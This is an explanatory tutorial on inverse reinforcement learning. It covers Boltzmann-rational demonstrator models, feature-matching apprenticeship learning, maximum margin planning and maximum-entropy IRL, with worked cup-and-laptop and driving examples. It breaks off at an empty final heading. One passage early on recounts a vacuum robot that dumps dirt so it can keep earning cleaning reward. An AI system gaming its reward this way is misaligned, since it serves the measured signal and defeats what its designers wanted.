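# Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Inferring a Cost Function from a Noisily Optimal Human

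## The problem and the noisy-optimiser model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what a person was trying to achieve from demonstrations, which are recordings of the states the person passed through and the actions they took while doing a task. The result is a cost function, which gives each state and action a number to keep low. A robot can then use that cost to plan, even in places where nobody has shown it what to do. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a given reward and learns good behaviour. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, and the literature uses both. Control engineers call IRL inverse optimal control, a name that Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, prefers as the older and more widely used.

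### Why not write the cost down, or copy the actions?

Planners for walking robots and off-road vehicles need a cost function that turns sensor readings and a model of the surroundings into a single number. Engineers usually write this function by hand, which Bagnell describes as difficult and time-consuming. Much of the difficulty is in setting the trade-offs. It is easy to list things a driver cares about, such as red lights, pavements and pedestrians, but much harder to say exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, an example from *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to the field.

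A hand-written cost can also go wrong when a robot optimises it well. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best plan is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. The designer wanted a clean floor but rewarded the act of cleaning, which usually goes along with one.

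An engineer can copy the person's behaviour without inferring a cost function. In behaviour cloning, the engineer collects pairs of states and expert actions, then trains a model, such as a neural network, to match the expert's actions. The method is simple and often works, but Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that small errors accumulate. A slightly wrong action puts the robot in a state slightly unlike any in the recordings, where its next action is likely to be worse, so it drifts further from the recorded states. Engineers can reduce the drift by letting the robot run, asking the expert what to do in the states it reached, and retraining on the answers. This takes more of the expert's time, and the robot still only imitates the expert's actions.

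The same textbook illustrates the difference between the two methods with a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. Behaviour cloning might learn to turn right at a particular junction, which is no help at a junction the expert never visited. IRL might learn that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and a planner can apply that preference on any street with a speed limit. A cost can also transfer to a different body. A robot arm may be unable to reproduce the movements of a human elbow, but it can still try to keep a cup level. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient. IRL has this advantage only if the inferred cost is right in situations that nobody demonstrated, which is not guaranteed.

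### States, actions and costs

A state describes everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. The dynamics determine how an action changes the state, possibly with some randomness. A policy gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. A trajectory, written ξ, is any sequence of states and actions, whether or not anyone has performed it.

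Most early methods, and many later ones, assume a linear cost. The designer chooses a handful of features, which are measured properties such as distance travelled or closeness to an obstacle, and the cost of a step is a weighted sum of them:

c(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Here each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. The total cost of a trajectory is the sum of the costs of its steps, C(ξ) = w · f(ξ), where f(ξ) lists the feature counts, which are the sums of each feature over the trajectory. Two trajectories with equal feature counts therefore have the same cost, even if they look different to a person. The designer supplies the features, and IRL infers the weights.

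To test a guess at the weights, an algorithm must compute the behaviour those weights would produce. Finding good behaviour for a given cost is called the forward problem, and is itself hard. Gammelli and colleagues describe the usual IRL algorithm as a loop that adjusts the weights, solves for the best policy under them, compares the result with the observed behaviour, and repeats. Much of the research in the field has tried to reduce the computation needed to solve for the policy.

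### From Kalman to Ng and Russell

Researchers studied this problem before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba, in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and the constraints on a system and looked for the criterion that would lead to that policy. Soon afterwards Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, gave a complete analysis of a narrow case, with a linear system, a linear control law, a single control variable and a quadratic cost. He wanted to find all the cost functions for which a given control law is optimal, so he expected the answer to be a set that might contain more than one. Other engineers in the 1960s applied the idea to people operating manual controls. They assumed that the operator was optimising something and tried to compute what it was.

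Russell (1998) brought the problem to machine learning in the three-page *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000) gave it its first full treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They intended it for teaching skills to machines and for finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

Their central result covers a world with finitely many states. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and suppose the expert's policy takes action 1 everywhere (relabelling the actions makes this true of any deterministic policy). Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under that action and Pₐ the table under some other action a. Let γ, a number below 1, discount later rewards. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

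(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry, where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the expert can expect from each state onwards. Multiplying it by P₁ gives the average prospects after the expert's action, and multiplying it by Pₐ gives the prospects after deviating once. The inequality therefore requires that no single deviation ever leads somewhere better.

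If R is zero in every state, both sides of the inequality are zero and the condition holds, whatever the expert did. **An all-zero cost makes every behaviour optimal**, so it passes any test that checks only whether the human behaved optimally. If some other R satisfies the inequality, so does any positive multiple of it, and so does R with the same constant added in every state, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Many further solutions differ in ways that would affect a robot's behaviour. The problem is therefore ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer. Ng and Russell named this degeneracy as a key issue for all three of their algorithms.

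They resolved this ambiguity by adding preferences of their own. Among all rewards that make the expert optimal, their method looks for one that makes the expert's action beat the next-best action by as much as possible. It caps the size of the rewards to keep this gap finite, and penalises their total size, which pushes most of them to zero. Because the conditions are all linear, a standard linear program can find the solution. These preferences are sensible, but every candidate explains the demonstrations equally well, so the choice among them depends only on the preference for clear margins and sparse rewards.

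The two algorithms that start from a complete policy also need information that is rarely available. Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that nobody has a table of what a given driver would do in every situation, though recordings of real traffic are easy to get. Ng and Russell's third algorithm works from sampled trajectories like these. It still assumes that the expert is optimal, and Ng and Russell listed suboptimal behaviour as a problem for later work. This problem arises immediately with human demonstrators, who hesitate, get distracted, and take different routes to the same place on different days.

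### The noisy optimiser

Most later methods replace the perfect expert with a noisy one. The person can follow any trajectory, but cheap ones are more likely, and the probability falls exponentially as the cost rises:

P(ξ) = exp(−β C(ξ)) / Z

Z is the partition function, the sum of exp(−β C) over all possible trajectories (an integral if trajectories vary continuously). Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Z is often impossible to compute directly because there are too many trajectories. Someone with four possible moves at each of twenty steps, for example, has about a trillion. But Z cancels when we compare the probabilities of two trajectories, so the odds depend only on the difference in their costs.

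The rationality parameter β sets how closely the modelled person sticks to low-cost choices. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, so demonstrations would provide no information about the cost. As β goes to infinity, the model approaches a perfect optimiser. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) describes the same range. Between these extremes, each extra unit of cost multiplies a trajectory's probability by exp(−β), which is about 0.37 when β is 1 and 0.14 when β is 2. Papers often call the model Boltzmann-rational because it has the same form as the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for the energies of particles.

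The noisy-optimiser formula originates in a 1959 proposal by the psychologist Duncan Luce that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is available. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains how the formula builds on this axiom, which implies that each option has a positive desirability and that a person picks it with probability equal to its share of the total. Setting desirability to the exponential of reward gives the Luce–Shepard choice rule, and applying that rule to whole trajectories gives the noisy optimiser.

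Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, sets out the classical argument for using the exponential rather than another increasing function, which also goes back to Luce. Its axiom is that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their value. With three options a, b and c, the odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. The function that turns differences into odds must therefore turn sums into products, and among increasing functions only exponentials do that. The argument needs the third option because, with only two, any increasing function of the difference satisfies the axiom and the exponential is an assumption.

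Economists derive the same rule from the logit model, in which each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly the exponential ones. Other distributions give different probabilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that random-utility models, the broader family in which people maximise a randomly perturbed value, are widely used in marketing research and are a plausible account of noisy choice. A study of Pittsburgh taxi routes introduced another derivation to IRL, from the principle of maximum entropy.

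The rule has since spread beyond demonstrations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it as a common model for many kinds of human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how the reward models that AI developers train on human comparisons also commonly rely on it.

### A cup and a laptop

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee across a room. The short route has length 2 but passes over a laptop, while the long route has length 3 and avoids it. The cost is length plus w times the number of laptops passed over, where w is unknown, so the short route costs 2 + w and the long one costs 3. A person does the task ten times and takes the long route eight times.

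Under the noisy-optimiser model, the odds of long over short are exp(−3β) divided by exp(−β(2 + w)), which simplifies to exp(β(w − 1)). The observed odds are 8 to 2, or 4. Taking logarithms gives

β(w − 1) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

With β = 1, w is about 2.39. With β = 2, w is about 1.69. A steadier person needs a smaller difference in cost to produce the same lopsided choices. Other results out of ten would have given other weights:

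| Long route taken | w if β = 1 | w if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 times | 1.85 | 1.42 |
| 8 times | 2.39 | 1.69 |
| 9 times | 3.20 | 2.10 |
| 10 times | no finite value | no finite value |

One trip more or less moves the estimate a good deal, so ten demonstrations are not many.

A perfect optimiser would always take the long route if w were above 1 and always take the short one if w were below 1. It would mix the two only if they had exactly the same cost, which means w = 1. So if we assume perfect optimisation, we have to conclude that this person, who went round the laptop eight times in ten, did not care which way to go. We would conclude the same about someone who went over the laptop eight times in ten. Imperfect demonstrations become informative under the noise model because it uses these proportions, which the perfect model ignores. In the last row of the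 table, all ten routes are long and the estimate of w increases without limit, because a perfectly consistent person shows that the laptop matters more than the detour but not how much more.

The calculation also depends on what counts as a route. Suppose the long way round the table comes in three versions a few centimetres apart, all of length 3. The formula treats them as three separate options, so the odds of going round become 3 exp(β(w − 1)). With β = 1, the same eight trips in ten now give w ≈ 1.29 instead of 2.39, though neither the person nor the laptop has changed. This happens because Luce's axiom ignores how similar the options are. Bobu and colleagues proposed a correction that gives less weight to trajectories with many close neighbours. They tested it on people choosing routes across a grid. When similar routes were added, people's choices shifted less than the uncorrected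 formula predicts.

So far the weight on length has been fixed at 1. If that is unknown as well, call it v, and the equation becomes

β(w − v) = ln 4

One equation cannot determine two weights, even with β known. At β = 1, the pairs v = 1, w = 2.39 and v = 2, w = 3.39 fit the ten trips equally well. But they lead to different choices in a second room where the detour adds 2 units of length instead of 1. Under the first pair, going round adds 2 to the cost and going over the laptop adds 2.39, so a robot that minimises cost goes round. Under the second, going round adds 4 and going over the laptop adds 3.39, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop.

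Suppose the person splits their trips evenly in the second room. This adds the equation β(w − 2v) = 0, which together with the earlier equation gives βv ≈ 1.39 and βw ≈ 2.77, so the laptop is worth twice as much as a unit of length. If we assumed the person was a perfect optimiser, the same behaviour would require w = v in the first room and w = 2v in the second. Both hold only if v = w = 0, which is the all-zero cost again.

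Even now, β itself remains unknown. A person with β = 1 and weights of 1.39 and 2.77 makes exactly the same choices, with the same probabilities, as a person with β = 2 and weights half that size. No number of further rooms would separate them, because β and the weights enter the formula only as a product. Pitis states the general rule: choice data identify only the product of β and the scale of the reward. Researchers therefore fix one of them by convention, for instance by setting β to 1 or the weight on length to 1. (Whether the rest of a cost can be recovered is a harder question, and the answer depends on the dynamics and on how many environments the demonstrations cover.)

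The missing scale doesn't matter for a robot that only takes the lowest-cost route, because doubling every weight leaves that route unchanged. It matters when an engineer adds a cost from another source, such as battery use measured in its own units. The robot's choice then depends on how large 2.77 is in those units, which can't be determined from the ten trips.

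## Simulated highway driving: matching the expert's features

A robot that only has to do a task as well as its teacher may not need the teacher's true weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004) built a method on this observation in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and tried it on a simulated highway. Both could drive, but they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well.

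### Why matching is enough

Abbeel and Ng work with rewards, so for now a positive weight means the driver wants more of that feature. The designer chooses k features φ, each between 0 and 1, and the reward in state s is w*·φ(s). The true weights w* are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward for any single step between −1 and 1. As before, γ discounts later rewards.

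To describe a policy π, add up each feature along a trajectory, discounting later steps, and average over the trajectories the policy produces:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

Abbeel and Ng call this list of k numbers the policy's feature expectations. Because the reward is linear, the policy's expected total reward is w*·μ(π), so policies with equal feature expectations earn the same expected reward.

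Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose the robot has a policy π̃ whose own feature expectations lie within a distance ε of them. Then

|w*·μ(π̃) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The second holds because w* has length at most 1. The argument works for any weights of length at most 1, so the robot performs within ε of the expert whichever of them are the true ones. It also doesn't require the expert to be optimal, so a robot that matches a mediocre driver's features will do about as well as that driver.

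### Finding a policy that matches

The algorithm needs a model or simulator of the dynamics and an estimate of μ_E, which comes from averaging the discounted features over the demonstrations. It starts with an arbitrary policy and then repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
2. If t is no larger than ε, stop.
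3. Otherwise solve the forward problem for those weights and add the resulting policy to the list.

Step 1, the inverse reinforcement learning step, is the same quadratic program that a support vector machine (a standard classifier) solves to separate two sets of points. When the loop stops, no admissible weights put the expert more than ε ahead of every policy on the list. So under the true weights, at least one of these policies is nearly as good as the expert, but the algorithm cannot identify which one. A person can choose a policy, or the robot can use a mixture, picking one policy at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. The designer sets the probabilities so that the mixture's feature expectations are as close as possible to μ_E.

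In one example, a three-lane road has two features, the shares of time a car spends in the right and middle lanes. The expert's shares are (0.6, 0.4), and the first policy always drives in the left lane, which gives (0, 0). The weights that give the expert the largest lead over this policy point in the direction (0.6, 0.4), and the best policy under them stays in the right lane, at (1, 0). The next weights maximise the expert's lead over whichever of the two policies scores higher. They are (0, 1), and the best policy under them stays in the middle lane, at (0, 1). After that, no weights score the expert above all three policies, because choosing the right-lane policy 60% of the time and the middle-lane policy 40% of the time matches the expert's shares exactly.

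Neither guess at the weights was right. If the expert was really optimising a reward in these two features, the right and middle lanes must have been equally good. The robot's driving may not look like the expert's either. The expert might spend most of every trip in the right lane and move out to overtake, while the robot makes some trips entirely in one lane and some entirely in the other. (Many policies and mixtures can share the same feature expectations, and the maximum-entropy method supplies a principle for choosing among them.)

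Abbeel and Ng also give a projection version, which needs no quadratic-program solver. It keeps one running mixture of policies and sets the next weights to μ_E minus the mixture's feature expectations. After finding the best policy for those weights, it shifts the mixture towards that policy by the amount that brings the feature expectations closest to μ_E. In the example, the first two rounds find the same two policies as before, but after the second round the mixture's feature expectations are (0.42, 0.29), and 28% of the mixture is still on the useless left-lane policy. Later rounds reduce this share only gradually. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) recognised the procedure as an optimisation method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. They added steps that take weight away from bad earlier policies. With these steps,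 the number of rounds grows with log(1/ε), whereas the original bound grows roughly with 1/ε².

### What the guarantees cover

For both versions, Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most of the order of

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) )

The proof shows that as long as the distance to the expert exceeds ε, each round shrinks it by at least a fixed factor. The expert's feature expectations also have to be estimated from a finite number of demonstrations, m. To come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

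m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Neither formula depends on the number of states, so a larger world does not by itself require more demonstrations. With 15 features, a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible total reward and 95% confidence, the second formula still gives about 19,000 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment had 15 features and used one demonstration per style, so the bound explains little of its success.

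The true reward may also not be exactly linear in the features. Suppose it equals w*·φ(s) plus an error of magnitude at most e in any state. Over a whole run, the error changes the expert's total reward and the robot's by at most e/(1 − γ) each, so the robot does at most ε + 2e/(1 − γ) worse than the expert. The added loss averages at most 2e per step, which is harmless if the features miss only a slight preference, but if they miss something important, e is large and the bound guarantees very little.

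A robot can also sometimes do better than match the expert. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) treats the problem as a game in which one player picks the weights and the other picks the policy. The resulting policy can be substantially better than the expert's. According to Zahavy and colleagues, the method's weights are never negative, which amounts to knowing in advance that every feature is desirable. A policy with more of every feature than the expert's is then better, whatever the weights. The method also reduces the bound on the number of rounds by a factor of about k.

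### The gridworld

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions of 16 by 16. Each region had one feature, equal to 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere, and a one in ten chance of carrying a reward. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. An optimal policy served as the expert. The projection version converged slightly faster than the max-margin version.

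They then varied the number of demonstrations and compared the method with direct mimicry. The simplest mimic repeated the expert's action in cells that appeared in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. Two others learned one rule for each region. One chose actions as often as the expert did there, and the other always took the expert's most common action. IRL approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the simplest mimic needed, because IRL has to match only 64 numbers, while the mimic needs demonstrations covering most of the 16,384 cells. The region-by-region mimics did better than the simplest one at first but never reached the expert's level, because a single rule per region is too coarse. Specifying which regions carried rewards further reduced the number of demonstrations IRL needed.

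This was a favourable test, since the expert was optimal and the true reward was exactly linear in the features.

### Five ways to drive

In the driving simulator, the car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It can drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side, and leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features record the car's position across the road. The other ten record the distance in car lengths to the nearest car in the same lane, where zero means a collision.

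One of the authors demonstrated each of five styles for two minutes, which gave 1,200 samples per style. The "nice" driver puts avoiding collisions first, then prefers the right lane, the middle lane, the left lane, and off the road, in that order. The "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. The third driver stays in the right lane and leaves the road on that side to avoid cars. The fourth drives off the road on the right and comes back to hit cars. The fifth stays in the middle lane and ignores the other cars. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and a person then inspected the resulting policies and picked one.

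The table gives the main feature expectations as percentages of driving time, with the teacher's figure first and the learned policy's second.

| Style | In collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0 / 0.0 | 13 / 9 | 20 / 23 | 60 / 60 | 7 / 8 |
| Nasty | 11.7 / 13.3 | 6 / 10 | 47 / 32 | 47 / 58 | 0 / 0 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 71 / 74 | 29 / 26 |
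| Right lane, nasty | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 29 / 27 | 71 / 73 |
| Middle lane | 6.0 / 5.4 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the learned policy reproduced the driving style in every case. The match was loosest for the nasty driver, who split the time evenly between the middle and right lanes, while the learned policy favoured the right. Nobody had written down a true reward to score the policies against. The features also omit the number of lane changes, which Abbeel and Ng had listed among the things drivers care about, so a policy could change lanes far more often than the expert and still match every number in the table.

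The weights behind these policies are less reliable than the behaviour, and Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. Some make sense, such as the collision weight, which is −0.077 for the nice driver and +0.234 for the nasty one. But the nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left, and the weights are almost identical, at 0.0078 for the middle and 0.0077 for the left. For the middle-lane driver, the right lane has a weight of −0.51 and the left −0.28, though the driver never entered either and gave no sign of which was worse. Driving off the road has a weight close to zero on both sides. If the middle lane were closed, these weights would favour leaving the road over using either open lane, though the driver never left the road.

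### Maximum margin planning

An off-road vehicle's planner finds the lowest-cost path across whatever map it has, and the engineer wants that to be a path a person would choose. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) therefore learn from demonstrations on several maps, with different starts and goals. They look for a cost, linear in the features, under which the planner reproduces the person's path, without assuming that the person was optimising anything.

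In terms of costs again, let ξ_E be the demonstrated path. The method requires that for every other path ξ between the same endpoints,

w·f(ξ_E) ≤ w·f(ξ) − L(ξ)

The loss L(ξ) measures how far a path ξ departs from the demonstration, for example by counting the cells it visits that the person did not. The larger the loss, the more the path's cost must exceed the demonstration's, which rules out the all-zero cost function. Since multiplying all the weights by a large number would widen any gap, the method looks for the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints. It also includes slack, which lets a demonstration violate the constraints with a penalty.

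There are too many paths to check one by one, but checking the path that comes closest to breaking the constraint is enough. To find that path, the algorithm subtracts the loss from the cost map and runs an ordinary planner. It then raises the weights of features more common on the planner's path, lowers the weights of those more common on the person's path, and repeats. *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) uses a margin of the same kind to learn a self-driving car's cost weights from human driving.

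Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on satellite images, with features built from five classes of colour. After a single demonstration, the planner behaved similarly in a region it had not seen, following roads if the demonstration had followed a road and keeping to the trees if the demonstration had done so. On a second data set, from a helicopter's laser scans, they also trained a classifier to predict the person's next step, which it did correctly 70 to 85% of the time, but it produced poor paths. Costs learned from terrain that a person had labelled as low-cost or high-cost looked reasonable on a map, but the planner did significantly worse with them than with the costs learned from paths.

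### When no cost makes the person best

The margin constraints can conflict when people are inconsistent. In the cup and laptop example, suppose the weight on length is fixed at 1 and the loss for choosing the other route is 1. A trip by the long route requires 3 ≤ 2 + w − 1, so w must be at least 2. A trip by the short route requires 2 + w ≤ 3 − 1, so w can be at most 0. The person who took the long route eight times in ten made both kinds of trip, so no weight satisfies all the constraints.

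Adding slack resolves the conflict in favour of the majority. If the penalty is proportional to the violation and the preference for small weights is slight, the result is w = 2 whether six, eight or all ten of the ten trips are long. The noisy-optimiser model gave 2.39 for eight long trips and no finite value for ten. The margin method can therefore handle a perfectly consistent person, but it discards the proportions that made imperfect demonstrations informative. Squaring the penalty, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their experiments, recovers some of that information, giving w = 1.6 for eight long trips and 2 for ten. With either penalty, the result depends on the loss the designer chose and does not give the probability that the person takes each route. Gammelli and colleagues point out a related weakness in Abbeel and Ng's method. With an imperfect expert, its search for weights can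 end at all zeros with a margin of zero, which slack helps to prevent.

A single demonstration can distort the learned costs. *Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009), which presents LEARCH, a successor to maximum margin planning, describes a person who draws a path across uniform grass and takes a very wide detour around an obstacle. Every patch of grass has the same features and therefore the same cost, so a shorter path always has a lower total cost. If the person's path crosses 12 cells and the planner's crosses 10, every update lowers the cost of grass until it reaches zero, which many planners cannot accept. Even before then, the cost of grass becomes too low for the planner to reproduce other, sensible demonstrations. Ratliff and colleagues found that this happens to a small degree in a high percentage of human examples, because people often draw paths a few per cent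 longer than necessary.

One remedy is to normalise each path's counts before comparing them (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2008, *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*). On uniform grass, the two paths then have the same normalised counts, so the updates stop. Another is to treat the drawn path as approximate and compare the planner's path with the lowest-cost path inside a corridor around the drawn one. The problem is then no longer convex and can have several local solutions, so finding the best cost function is not guaranteed. In practice, the solutions were satisfactory as long as there were more than a few demonstrations.

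### Crusher

LEARCH also replaces the linear cost with the exponential of a learned function, which keeps every cost positive and lets costs differ much more between good and bad ground. In each round it labels the features on the planner's path +1 and those on the person's path −1, fits a regression to the labels, and adds a small multiple of the result to the logarithm of the cost. The regression can be linear, a tree or a neural network. On one satellite image, linear maximum margin planning could do no better than take the shortest path, while the exponential version reproduced the person's behaviour on unseen ground within six rounds.

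Ratliff and colleagues used LEARCH on Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle for rough terrain. People drew example paths on overhead images, and the algorithm used these paths to produce cost maps, which Crusher used to plan long routes. Engineers had previously tuned such maps by hand, which usually took several days per site. On one site of about 60 square kilometres, a team member who had not worked on the maps drew a separate set of test paths. The average loss on these paths was 0.551 with the learned map and 0.675 with the hand-tuned one.

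Crusher also drove two courses with each kind of map. On the first, it travelled slightly further with the learned map than with the hand-tuned one, 6.63 kilometres against 6.49, but went faster and built up 23% less cost. The worst terrain it encountered had a cost of 23.6, against 264.5 with the hand-tuned map. On the second course, the total cost with the learned map was 15% lower than with the hand-tuned map and 33% lower than with no map. The costs in both comparisons came from the vehicle's own sensors, which measured the ground in much finer detail than the overhead images did. But engineers had spent several years hand-tuning the function that turned those readings into costs. In all, Crusher drove more than 600 kilometres on learned maps in trials that its sponsor monitored.

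## Pittsburgh taxi routes: the maximum-entropy method

Many ways of behaving share the same feature counts, so matching an expert's counts still leaves a robot's behaviour largely open. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing among them and tried it on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their companion study, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), gives an example of how badly a model can imitate a driver while matching the driver's counts. The driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could reproduce both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, in which it drives in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges.

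### The least committed distribution

The rule comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who argued in 1957 that when several probability distributions fit the known facts, we should pick the one with the highest entropy. For a distribution over paths, the entropy is

H(P) = −Σ P(ξ) ln P(ξ)

where the sum runs over all paths. It is zero when one path has all the probability and largest when every path is equally likely. Picking the highest entropy therefore means favouring particular paths no more than the facts require.

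In a variant of the cup and laptop example, the long way round has three versions, all of length 3, and the person crosses the laptop on 20% of trips. Any division of the other 80% among the three long versions matches the person's feature counts. Assigning all of it to one version gives an entropy of 0.50, while dividing it evenly gives 1.38, the highest possible value. The counts provide no evidence for any other division.

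The general solution takes a few lines. Write f̃ for the average feature counts of the demonstrations. We want the P that maximises H(P) while satisfying Σ P(ξ) f(ξ) = f̃ and Σ P(ξ) = 1. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here wᵢ for feature i and ν for the total probability, and sets the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) to zero:

−ln P(ξ) − 1 − w·f(ξ) − ν = 0

Solving for P(ξ), and collecting the constants into Z, gives

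P(ξ) = exp(−w·f(ξ)) / Z

This is the noisy-optimiser formula with β = 1 and a linear cost, and the multipliers are the cost weights.

Luce's axiom and the logit model reach the same formula from assumptions about how people choose. The maximum-entropy derivation makes no such assumptions and starts from an observer who knows only the feature counts and doesn't want to infer more than they support. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention another argument for the principle that treats prediction as a game. An adversary picks the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, and the predictor's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The maximum-entropy distribution minimizes the worst-case expected penalty.

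### Fitting the weights

The derivation gives the form of the distribution but not the values of the weights. Those come from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

L(w) = −w·f̃ − ln Z(w)

The derivative of ln Z(w) is minus the feature counts that the model expects, so the gradient is

∇L(w) = E[f(ξ)] − f̃

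where E averages over the model's own distribution. If the model uses a feature more than the person did, the algorithm raises that feature's cost. If the model uses it less, the cost comes down. The gradient is zero exactly when the two sets of counts match, so maximising likelihood and maximising entropy subject to matching lead to the same weights.

In the cup example with one short route and one long one, suppose the search starts at w = 1, where both routes cost 3. The model crosses the laptop 50% of the time and the person crosses it 20% of the time, so the gradient is 0.3, and a step size of 1 raises w to 1.3. The model now crosses the laptop 43% of the time. The next two steps raise w to 1.53 and 1.70, and it settles at 2.39, the value that the odds gave directly. L(w) has a single peak when the dynamics are deterministic, so it doesn't matter where the search starts.

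At the peak, the model's expected cost equals the person's under any cost that is linear in the same features, which is the guarantee Abbeel and Ng gave. The guarantee holds for a robot that samples its route from the fitted distribution. A robot that always takes the lowest-cost route would go around the laptop every time, so its feature counts would not match the person's.

If a person goes around the laptop ten times out of ten, the gradient never reaches zero and w grows without limit. But ten trips give only a rough estimate of the person's habits, so we can let the model's count differ from the observed one by up to 0.1. Then w stops rising at 3.20, when the model crosses the laptop one time in ten. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result of Dudík and Schapire showing that this kind of tolerance is equivalent to penalizing each weight in proportion to its size. They also note that the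 number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas it grows linearly for the techniques behind margin methods.

The likelihood view also covers costs that are not weighted sums of features. Gleave and Toyer show that the gradient keeps the same form, with the derivative of the cost replacing the feature counts. The argument from entropy does not apply to such costs, but the method still seems to work well in practice.

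### Adding up paths without listing them

Each gradient step needs the model's expected counts, which are averages over every possible path. A real road network has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute these counts with dynamic programming, in two passes over the network.

The backward pass starts at the destination. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(−cost) over all paths from s to the destination, with Z = 1 at the destination itself. Every path from s begins with some road a and continues from the place s′ where that road leads, so

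Z(s) = Σₐ exp(−c(s, a)) Z(s′)

Repeating this update spreads the totals outwards from the destination until they cover the map. The probability of taking road a at s is then the share of Z(s) that comes from paths beginning with a.

The forward pass starts with a probability of 1 at the origin and distributes it along the roads in these proportions. Adding up the probability that flows through each road gives the expected number of times a trip uses that road under the model. Multiplying this number by the road's features and summing over all roads gives the expected feature counts.

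Suppose three paths lead from A to B, each with a total cost of 2. Path 3 is a single road. Paths 1 and 2 share a road of cost 1 from A to a junction M, where they split into two roads of cost 1 each. The backward pass gives Z(M) = 2e⁻¹ and Z(A) = e⁻¹ × 2e⁻¹ + e⁻² = 3e⁻². Because Z(M) includes both roads beyond M, two thirds of Z(A) comes through M, and the model sends two thirds of its trips that way. The forward pass then divides those trips equally at M, so each path ends up with a third of the total. The passes handle each move from each state only once per step, however many paths there are.

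The published algorithm computes the expected counts only approximately, a flaw that went unnoticed for years. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) showed this in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Ziebart confirmed it to them. They also showed that most of the implementations available online used the same approximation. They wrote an exact version that also accepts demonstrations of different lengths, and in their experiments it recovered rewards better than the approximate versions did.

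### Twenty-five taxi drivers

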